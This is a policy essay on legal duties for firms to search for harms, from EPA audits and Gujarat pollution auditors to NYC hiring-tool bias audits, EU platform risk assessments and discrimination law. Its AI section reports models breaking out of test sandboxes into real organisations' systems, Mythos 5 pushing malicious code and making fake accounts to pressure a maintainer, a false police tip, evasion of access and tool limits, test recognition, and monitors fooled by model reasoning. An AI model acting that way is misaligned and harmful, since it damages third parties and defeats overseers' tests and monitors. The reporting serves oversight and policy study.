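The EPA's audit policy, which reduces fines for firms that report their own violations, has let researchers check whether firms that promise to look for problems actually do. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms that voluntarily disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also scrutinized these firms less afterwards, which Toffel and Short think was justified.

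Firms had at first used the policy mostly to disclose paperwork violations, so this result is better than one might expect. But a firm can report a missing form and also start checking its pipes for leaks.

An earlier version of the study was less reassuring. In it, Toffel and Short found that accidental and other abnormal releases of toxic pollution became less common after plants with clean records committed to policing themselves, but they found no evidence of improvement at plants with worse records. A regulator that inspects every self-policing plant less often will therefore neglect some of the plants that most need inspecting.

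All of these plants volunteered, so some may have been planning to improve anyway. A compulsory duty would also cover plants that would never have volunteered. If those plants resemble the volunteers with bad records, many will do only the paperwork.

### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

Regulators who don't trust a firm to search for harms can require an outside auditor. But the auditor may want to please whoever pays it, as Peanut Corporation of America's auditor perhaps did.

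The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of highly polluting plants since 1996. An auditor visits the plant in three different seasons, measures the pollution in its air and waste water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator remove the licence of an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

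But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but plants paid an average of only 24,000, so some auditors probably skipped measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use, so it barely reviewed them. Industry then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them.

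Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and selected about half at random. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. For the selected plants, the researchers made four changes:

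- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central fund at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

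Near the end of the second year, engineers also made surprise visits to some of the plants that hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants were over the legal limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one just below the limit, because it passes without attracting attention.

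The next table covers all the pollutants and shows roughly what share of readings were within the legal limit.

| | According to the auditors | According to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Plant hires its own auditor | 85% | 56% |
| Researchers assign the auditor | 67% | 62% |

The difference between auditors' and engineers' findings fell from about 29 percentage points to about 5, so the new arrangement removed roughly 80% of the false reports of compliance. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more pollution at plants researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

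Pollution was also lower at the plants with assigned auditors, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the difference was in waste water, where pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower. For organic waste, a fall of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre. Plants without further treatment were discharging an average of 191 milligrams per litre, and the limit was 30. The reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

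A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the overall reduction shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. But they had reason to trust the high readings, because the same plants had polluted heavily before and had high readings for other pollutants. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but the benefit estimate depends on rough assumptions about the damage pollution does.

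The experiment was too small to test the four changes separately. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that engineers might eventually collude with the auditors they check. Around three in ten plants in each group filed no audit.

The method also works less well when a firm has to look for hazards that nobody has yet identified. The engineers could check an auditor because both measured the same pollutants at the same outlet with the same equipment. With unidentified hazards, an inspector has no reading to repeat. The inspector could still verify that the firm ran the tests it reported, but would find it much harder to show that the firm should have run others.

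### When firms report too much

A firm that fears punishment for missing something can also report everything. Banks must monitor customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to a government agency, which uses the reports to decide whom to investigate. A bank can be fined for failing to report money laundering. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, shows that if the fine is too high, banks report transactions they hardly suspect, and the agency can end up with more reports but less information.

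Suppose a report costs a bank $20 to file, and the bank is fined $1 million for each criminal transaction it fails to report. If the authorities always discover these failures, the bank saves money by reporting any transaction with more than a 1 in 50,000 chance of being criminal, which would include almost any unusual payment.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 unusual transactions, ten of which are money laundering, and investigators have time to examine 20. If the bank reports only the 20 it finds most suspicious, eight might be criminal, and the investigators will find all eight. If it reports 500, all ten criminal transactions may be among them. But if the longer list doesn't show which transactions the bank found most suspicious, and investigators can't tell which are serious, they will find an average of only 0.4 criminal transactions among the 20 they examine.

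Takáts suggests smaller fines and a fee for each report. A fee of $980 would raise the cost of a report to $1,000, and the bank would then report only transactions with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being criminal. Charging for reports makes firms use their own judgement before they take up the agency's time.

Both the United States and Europe moved from fixed reporting rules to a system in which banks assess the risk themselves, partly to reduce the number of needless reports. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that reporting still rose in most countries while the quality of the information fell, because banks and other firms feared sanctions for not reporting. The Netherlands avoided the problem. The new system resembled management-based regulation in leaving the judgement to the firm, but a firm that expects punishment for judging wrongly will report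 whenever it is in doubt.

Pressure on banks does not always have this effect. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) studied Italian banks before and after officials inspected them. Inspected banks filed more reports than they otherwise would have, especially when the authorities intervened afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Perhaps an inspector who looks at how a bank decides what to report can improve those decisions, whereas a fine for each missed case only encourages the bank to file more reports.

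A company that has to list its foreseeable risks could, like a nervous bank, protect itself by reporting too much. It could name several hundred risks in no particular order, so that nobody could later accuse it of missing one. The list might be entirely accurate and still useless to a regulator who wants to know which three or four risks the company's own engineers worry about. Asking the company to rank its risks and explain the ranking would make this tactic harder.

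### When firms really search

The most important condition is probably that someone outside the firm repeats part of the search. There is tentative evidence from Gujarat that the checks mattered apart from the change in pay. At plants that still hired their own auditors, an audit firm reported more accurately if engineers had recently repeated its readings at another client's plant. Duflo and colleagues think these firms had realised they could be checked anywhere.

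The person who searches should also not earn less for finding something bad. In Gujarat, the pollution that assigned auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when their pay began to depend on accuracy. Reports from the other plants showed no such jump. The pay change was not randomized, since all the assigned auditors moved to the new scheme together, but it is hard to think of another reason for such a sudden change.

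An accurate report changes what a firm does only if bad results have consequences for the firm. The Gujarat regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of its actions against plants at up to 1.5 times the pollution limit, compared with more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants were also the ones that reduced their pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Honest audits therefore did little about ordinary violations, which the regulator seldom punished severely. Publishing salmonella results likewise had no detectable effect on the worst chicken plants.

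Finally, regulators have to keep inspecting after a firm has promised to search. Short and Toffel (*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, 2010) studied American plants covered by the Clean Air Act and found that they were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a history of poor compliance. A plant that promises to search because an official has just caught it may mainly want to close the case, while regular inspections give it a lasting reason to do the work. Short and Toffel conclude that self-policing is useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement. American regulators rewarded self-policing plants with fewer inspections, which is risky because close supervision is part of what makes plants keep their promises.

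## What have searches for AI harms found so far?

In July 2023 New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144 applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions. Every year these employers must have an independent auditor measure how the tool treats people of different races and sexes, and publish the results on their website. They must also tell applicants that they use the tool.

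### How an auditor calculates an impact ratio

The impact ratio, used in the four-fifths rule, is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The auditor calculates it for men and women, for each racial or ethnic category, and for each combination of sex and race or ethnicity.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 100 | 62 | 62% | 1.00 |
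| White men | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.97 |
| White women | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.97 |
| Black women | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.73 |

An auditor who compared only men and women would get a ratio of 52.5 ÷ 61 = 0.86 for women, and one who compared only Black and white applicants would get 53.5 ÷ 60 = 0.89 for Black applicants. Both are above the 0.8 threshold. The problem appears only in the figure for Black women, so it matters that the law requires auditors to check combinations of sex and race.

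Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. The auditor then counts how many people in each group scored above the median. If 520 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women do so, the ratio for women is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.43, which the audit would not reveal. An audit may also combine results from many jobs and employers, and that kind of averaging hid the gaps in pymetrics's tool.

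The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Five months after the law took effect, 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%), according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024).

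Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can tell whether 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. An employer that says its recruiters give the score the same weight as the interview has no duty to audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use of a tool, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge that decision.

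An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have done the audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because researchers can count only the employers that comply.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. That could mean the tools are fair, but it could also mean that employers with bad results don't publish them. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and 30 get a ratio below 0.8. If 20 of the 70 with good results publish them, and only one of the 30 with bad results does, then about 95% of published audits will show good results even though 30% of the tools had ratios below 0.8.

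Employers have good reason to behave this way. Fines under the law run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation could cost at most $547,500 over a full year. A federal discrimination case can cost much more, and publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives people a reason to bring one. No federal rule protects an employer that publishes an honest audit. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a duty to disclose discourages testing, and New York lets employers avoid the duty by deciding that it doesn't apply to them.

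The law also puts the duty on employers, although most of them rent their software from vendors. Wright and colleagues point out that employers and their auditors usually can't examine the model's inner workings or training data. The city has authority over employers within its borders but not over vendors based elsewhere. The city also keeps no central collection of audits, so anyone comparing them has to search employers' websites one at a time.

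### The auditors who checked the city's work

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by waiting for complaints. When Wright and colleagues published their study, they knew of no complaints. A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, covering July 2023 to June 2025, found that the department had received two.

Misrouted complaints were part of the problem. The auditors called 311, the city's general helpline, with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls were misrouted, a figure the employment website Employsome also reports. If the city lost real complaints at the same rate, the two it received would mean that people had made about eight. That is still very few for a city of New York's size over two years, so a better helpline would probably not have changed much.

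The department also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors could not be sure these were violations because they faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers. But bad luck in choosing companies is unlikely to explain the difference, since both reviews covered the same ones. The department failed to see problems in the companies it had chosen. As in Gujarat, a second check by someone else showed that the first was unreliable.

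According to a newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble finding violations when an employer did not disclose its use of AI or post an audit. An official who reads only published audits will miss the employers that ignored the law completely.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and made 13 recommendations. The department agreed to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both firms told employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) surveyed state and local rules on AI in employment that August, and the New York development it highlighted was still the audit, rather than a fine or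 a court case. The city council has since ordered a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees (New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026)).

Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. Researchers would need to compare selection rates before and after the law, or between employers it covers and similar employers it doesn't, but few employers have published any rates.

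### Platforms that assess their own risks

The EU's Digital Services Act gives online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU a broader duty to look for harms. Each year, they must assess how their service could spread illegal content or harm things like fundamental rights, elections and children's well-being. They must assess these risks again before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. They must also pay for an independent audit and publish their reports, with confidential parts removed.

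The platforms published their first reports in late 2024. A coalition of civil society groups reviewed them in March 2025 and was disappointed. The platforms wrote a lot about harmful posts by users and much less about how their own design, such as the algorithm that recommends posts, might contribute to harm. They gave few figures that outsiders could use to judge whether their safeguards worked. A platform that blames harm on its users has an excuse not to test its algorithm, much as a meat plant did not have to monitor a hazard it had left off its list.

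The duty to assess a feature before launch has had at least one clear result. In April 2024 TikTok released an app in France and Spain that rewarded people with points for watching videos. The European Commission opened a case because TikTok had not first assessed the risks, particularly the risk that the rewards could be addictive for children. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The missing assessment was enough to open the case, without proof that any child had become addicted.

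A similar question arose about AI in early 2026. Users of the social network X were getting its built-in chatbot, Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. Some of the images appeared to show children. In January the Commission opened formal proceedings to establish whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether it had sent the Commission the required report before launch. Opening proceedings does not mean the Commission has found a breach.

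The UK's Online Safety Act has a comparable rule. Platforms had to complete their first assessment of illegal content by March 2025 and must update it before a significant change to the service. Ofcom, the regulator, opened an investigation of X in January 2026, partly to find out whether X had updated its assessment before making such a change to Grok. It had already fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information, including one for its risk assessment.

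The Grok images were public and caused an outcry, so neither regulator needed a search to learn about them. The search duty lets the regulators also investigate what X knew or should have found out before the first image appeared.

### Anthropic looks through its records

Developers of the most capable models have begun to search their own records, and in 2026 the results were often embarrassing. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models and data. Anthropic decided to check whether its own Claude models had done anything similar.

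Anthropic regularly tests how well its models can hack. A typical test asks the model to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. On 23 July, staff began reviewing the stored transcripts of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day they had found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them. In six runs, the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, they reached a database that held several hundred rows of real data.

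The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months before it looked, and then found it in a day. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions, so a regulator that relied on complaints from victims would have heard nothing from either of them.

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. A reviewer who reads a random 1% of the runs has about a 6% chance of reading at least one of the six bad ones (1 − 0.99⁶), and a reviewer who reads 10% would still miss all six more than half the time.

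### What the first search missed

Anthropic wanted to publish its July search quickly, so it used AI agents to work out which transcripts to check, and they overlooked a batch in which the model also had internet access. The company discovered this in August while assembling records for METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation that had been invited to investigate. The batch contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, about seven months before anyone noticed.

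On 9 September, Anthropic reported a later, much wider search. It had scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million, roughly 2%, that the first scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding the known cases is reassuring, since a method that missed them would be unlikely to find unknown ones. Still, Anthropic came across the fourth incident only because an outsider was about to examine its records.

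The company also changed its mind about what the incidents meant. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intends. It argued that the models had been told they were in a simulation and arguably had reason to believe it. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest model involved had stopped its attack when it identified the target as real.

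By September, most of that reassurance was gone. When researchers restarted the newest model from different points in its transcript, it kept attacking on most attempts. They also edited what another model, Claude Mythos 5, saw during its run to give it clearer evidence that the target was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its behavior changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

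Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both the first explanation and the correction. But if a law lets a firm run its own search for harms, the firm also gets to write the first account of the results. Here the first account was more favorable to the product than the evidence justified, and correcting it took more experiments.

Automated monitors can make a similar mistake. Anthropic tested several on the old transcripts. A new system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Another set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

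People also dismiss correct warnings. Anthropic trains its models partly by giving them tasks and rewarding success, and a badly designed task can teach a model to cheat. In April the company stopped changing these tasks for about a month and checked them. It flagged more than 10% as faulty in some way and returned those to training only after fixing them. It has since admitted that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

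In another case, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and give feedback, so they produced no warnings. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anyone who checked the usual logs would have seen no alarming conversations, and might easily have concluded that there were none.

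Anthropic's pre-release tests found none of these problems, and the company says they gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but has now added one. The EU and California both require large developers to assess risks before release, but a developer can do this in good faith and still not think of the situation that causes trouble.

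### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July, five days before Anthropic began its review, another of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent false information to the police. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model submitted the page's form, writing that it might have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

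The police learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. They then found the message in their records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Two days later, Anthropic published the case along with others in which Claude had done things it should not have on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four types. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state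 or local government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and the report is part of a new practice of publishing such findings more often. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches this kind of behaviour.

These cases don't contradict the result of the September search, because Anthropic considers them much less serious than the four break-ins. But they show how much a search depends on what the searcher is looking for. The family of a murder victim might think a false tip on a web form did harm, even though it looks harmless compared with a stolen database. The police had the false tip in their files for all 81 days and could not have known that a machine had written it.

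### Who found out, and how

OpenAI's models found a new flaw in order to escape, while Anthropic's used a connection that someone had left open by mistake. Anthropic found its incidents in a deliberate review, which it started only because of OpenAI's announcement. It described the result as "proactive", and for the organisations concerned it was, since nobody had complained. But no schedule or legal deadline had prompted the review, and without OpenAI's announcement, the transcripts from April might still be unread.

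The European legislator Brando Benifei complained, with reason, that the EU learned of the Hugging Face incident from OpenAI's blog. A regulator that relies on company blogs depends on each company to decide what to publish and when. The AI Office can now demand documents, but it first has to know there is something to ask about.

Publication had one advantage over a confidential report, which was that everyone saw it at the same time, including a competitor that began checking its own records two days later. A regulator informed privately could have had the same effect, or a larger one, by telling every developer to run the same check, whereas Anthropic could only encourage others to do so. In September OpenAI disclosed six more reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to Fortune.

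The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same month but discovered it differently. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test (UK AISI's *Incident Report*). AISI published an account a week later. It had deliberately given the models internet access, and in nine of its 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people or organisations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

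That is about one run in five. The rate in Anthropic's July review was six in 141,006, but the two are not comparable because most of Anthropic's runs gave the model no occasion to leave the exercise. A low overall rate does not prove safety, because the problem can still be common in a particular situation.

### Models that recognise a test

AISI then tried to find out why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the original test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent.

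UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often in these simulations but more often said that they were being tested. The newer models may therefore be better behaved, or better at spotting a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation matters more. In its own simulation of a similar exercise, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain the drop, but is cautious about how far the result applies outside a simulation.

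A new model can look much safer than its predecessor just because it recognises more tests. Suppose a model behaves badly 20% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 2% of the time when it thinks someone is testing it. If it recognises 30% of tests, testers will see bad behaviour in (0.3 × 2%) + (0.7 × 20%) = 14.6% of runs. If its successor recognises 80% of tests and is otherwise identical, they will see bad behaviour in (0.8 × 2%) + (0.2 × 20%) = 5.6% of runs, even though the new model behaves as badly as the old one outside the laboratory.

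A model that treats a test as a game may also behave worse in it than it would in ordinary use. In the July incidents, the models justified attacks with the idea that everything was simulated. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were not real. So a result is less reliable when the model recognises the test, but testers can't simply adjust it upwards or downwards.

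Models seem to be getting better at recognising tests. In April 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) described simulated tests that models could tell from real use about as well as by guessing. When AISI tested a group of models that included the newer Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, all of them could reliably tell the difference if asked (UK AISI). That result doesn't show that they would notice without being asked, or act on it.

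Anthropic has tried to measure that last step using the model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Investigators look for signs that the model regards a situation as a test and that this affects a substantive choice. They found such signs in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how this changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, a reader of the safety report cannot tell whether the 43% makes the other results look too good, too bad or about right.

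Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. When Anthropic's researchers questioned it about the July break-in, it was more likely to admit that it might have caused harm if they told it no outside observer would see the reply.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says it believes the situation is simulated. Mythos 5 said this about a situation involving real people, and its belief did not protect them.

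## How much searching can the law ask for?

Anthropic's first search of its records missed a break-in, and even after its second, much larger search, the company could have looked for other kinds of harm. No search is complete, so a law that requires one must make clear to developers and inspectors how much searching is enough.

### Where a search can stop

A fixed list of tests is the clearest standard. An auditor in New York City knows which impact ratios to calculate, and an inspector can quickly see whether any are missing. But a list covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. The city's audits compare applicants by sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejects most disabled applicants can pass.

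The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for "reasonably foreseeable" risks. Schuett (2022) analysed the draft law in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* and described this duty as a backup. Providers first meet specific requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight, and then look for the risks that remain.

Foreseeability limits which dangers a developer must consider, but not how hard it must look for each one. What is foreseeable also changes over time. Before July 2026, a developer might have argued that nobody could foresee a model attacking a real company, mistaking the attack for an exercise. Developers can no longer argue this because OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of their incidents.

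Reasonable care is a standard for effort. In American negligence cases, a court can weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would probably prevent, which Judge Learned Hand expressed as a formula in 1947. For example, a model might have a 10% chance of containing a fault that would do $1 million of harm. Each round of testing costs $10,000 and has a 50% chance of finding the fault if it exists, and the repair is inexpensive. The first round prevents $50,000 of expected harm. Each round that finds nothing makes the fault less likely, so a second is worth about $26,000, a third $14,000 and a fourth only $7,000, which is less than it costs. The developer should therefore stop after three, with about a 1.4% chance that the fault is still there.

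If the fault would do $1 billion of harm, the developer should run 13 rounds. The harm is a thousand times larger, but it justifies only about four times as much testing. The calculation depends on the 10%, though, which nobody knows for an unfamiliar danger.

### Models that are equally accurate but not equally fair

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a more specific duty for companies that use models in hiring, lending and housing. The proposal rests on model multiplicity, the finding in computer science that many models can be equally accurate overall and still make different mistakes.

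In this invented example, 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and 50 of each would do it well.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable women rejected | 30 | 10 |
| Unsuitable women accepted | 0 | 10 |
| Suitable men rejected | 0 | 10 |
| Unsuitable men accepted | 10 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Women selected | 20% | 50% |
| Men selected | 60% | 50% |

Both models are wrong about 40 of the 200 applicants. But model A selects women at a third of the rate for men, while model B selects both at the same rate. A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer model B and may never find it.

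Developers already build many versions of a model to find the most accurate one. Black and colleagues would have them also compare selection rates across groups, and choose the least discriminatory of the versions that perform about equally well. Black and colleagues accept that the improvement may be small, because a model that makes few mistakes leaves little room to distribute them differently. An improvement can also disappear when the model is used on new applicants, so developers have to check it on data they didn't use to build the model.

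Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to decide who gets a loan, let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones. It then tested every combination of the model's existing inputs, adjusted the settings that control how the model learns, and found several alternatives with smaller racial gaps in approval rates.

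Upstart and the monitor disagreed about whether the alternatives were accurate enough. Every measurement of accuracy has a margin of error. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had already accepted that uncertainty in its own model, so an alternative whose accuracy fell within that margin should serve its purposes too. Upstart refused, saying the change would make its models unacceptably less accurate.

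Both positions are understandable. Suppose a lender's model leads to losses of 5% of the money lent, give or take 0.3 percentage points. An alternative with losses of 5.2% falls within that margin, but if the difference is real, switching would cost the lender $2 million on every $1 billion it lends. The monitor's method is good for finding models worth considering, but it cannot settle whether a lender should have to bear that cost.

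The exercise took most of two years, even with Upstart's cooperation, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement. Black and colleagues conclude that the company should do the search itself while building the model.

### Who has to find the better model?

Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, an employer's practice can be illegal discrimination even if nobody intended to discriminate. The person suing must show that the practice disadvantages a group, and the employer must then justify it as a business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer's purpose with less impact on the group. When the practice is an algorithm, a rejected applicant is unlikely to find such an alternative without access to the data or the model.

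Black and colleagues would make a reasonable search part of the employer's justification. The proposal has some precedent. Several appeals courts in the 1970s required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed, and federal guidelines from 1978 expected employers to look for one. But in 1991 Congress explicitly gave the person suing the burden of proving an alternative, so a court could well reject the proposal.

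The proposal would give companies less reason to avoid looking for fairer models. A company would still create evidence against itself by finding a fairer model and rejecting it, but it could no longer justify the model it uses if it had never looked for a fairer one.

To meet the duty, a company would need processes for obtaining or estimating applicants' demographic data, measuring disparities before and after release, searching for alternatives, and deciding when to adopt one. It would also have to record why it stopped searching. Black and colleagues would presume that a company without these processes had failed to meet the duty. Beyond that minimum, they expect more effort where the disparity is larger, and they would require any step that pays for itself. Some steps cost little. In research on American tax audits, for example, models that predicted how much money an audit would recover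 had less disparate impact than models that predicted whether someone had cheated, and they needed no new data.

They also expect companies to follow best practice, partly so that a court can identify a company that does much less than its competitors. This comparison is risky if all the competitors do very little. Judges accepted weak anti-harassment policies partly because such policies were common, and they could accept weak searches for the same reason. Black and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring independent evidence that a practice works.

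### Disparate impact in late 2026

Black and colleagues suggested ways for four federal agencies to encourage or require these searches. All four have since moved in the opposite direction. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* links the change to an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the disparate impact doctrine from its credit rules, effective 21 July 2026 (Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). It is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the law (Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). The federal housing department proposed in January to withdraw its own disparate impact rule. In August the Federal Trade Commission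 gave up such cases, arguing that they exceed its authority (Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

The fourth agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, asked the Justice Department whether its interpretation of the doctrine was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel answered in June that it was not, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). In the office's view, an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The person suing must prove that an alternative would have less impact, work as well and cost no more. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins. Under that standard, a company in a dispute like Upstart's would probably win.

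The lawyers also object to the search itself. They argue that an employer often cannot know whether a hiring procedure disadvantages a group until it studies the question, so the 1978 guidelines bring race into almost every hiring decision. They add that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Black and colleagues had argued that choosing between models is lawful because the developer does not treat any individual differently by race. If the Office of Legal Counsel is right, an employer that chose a model for its racial results could face a discrimination claim.

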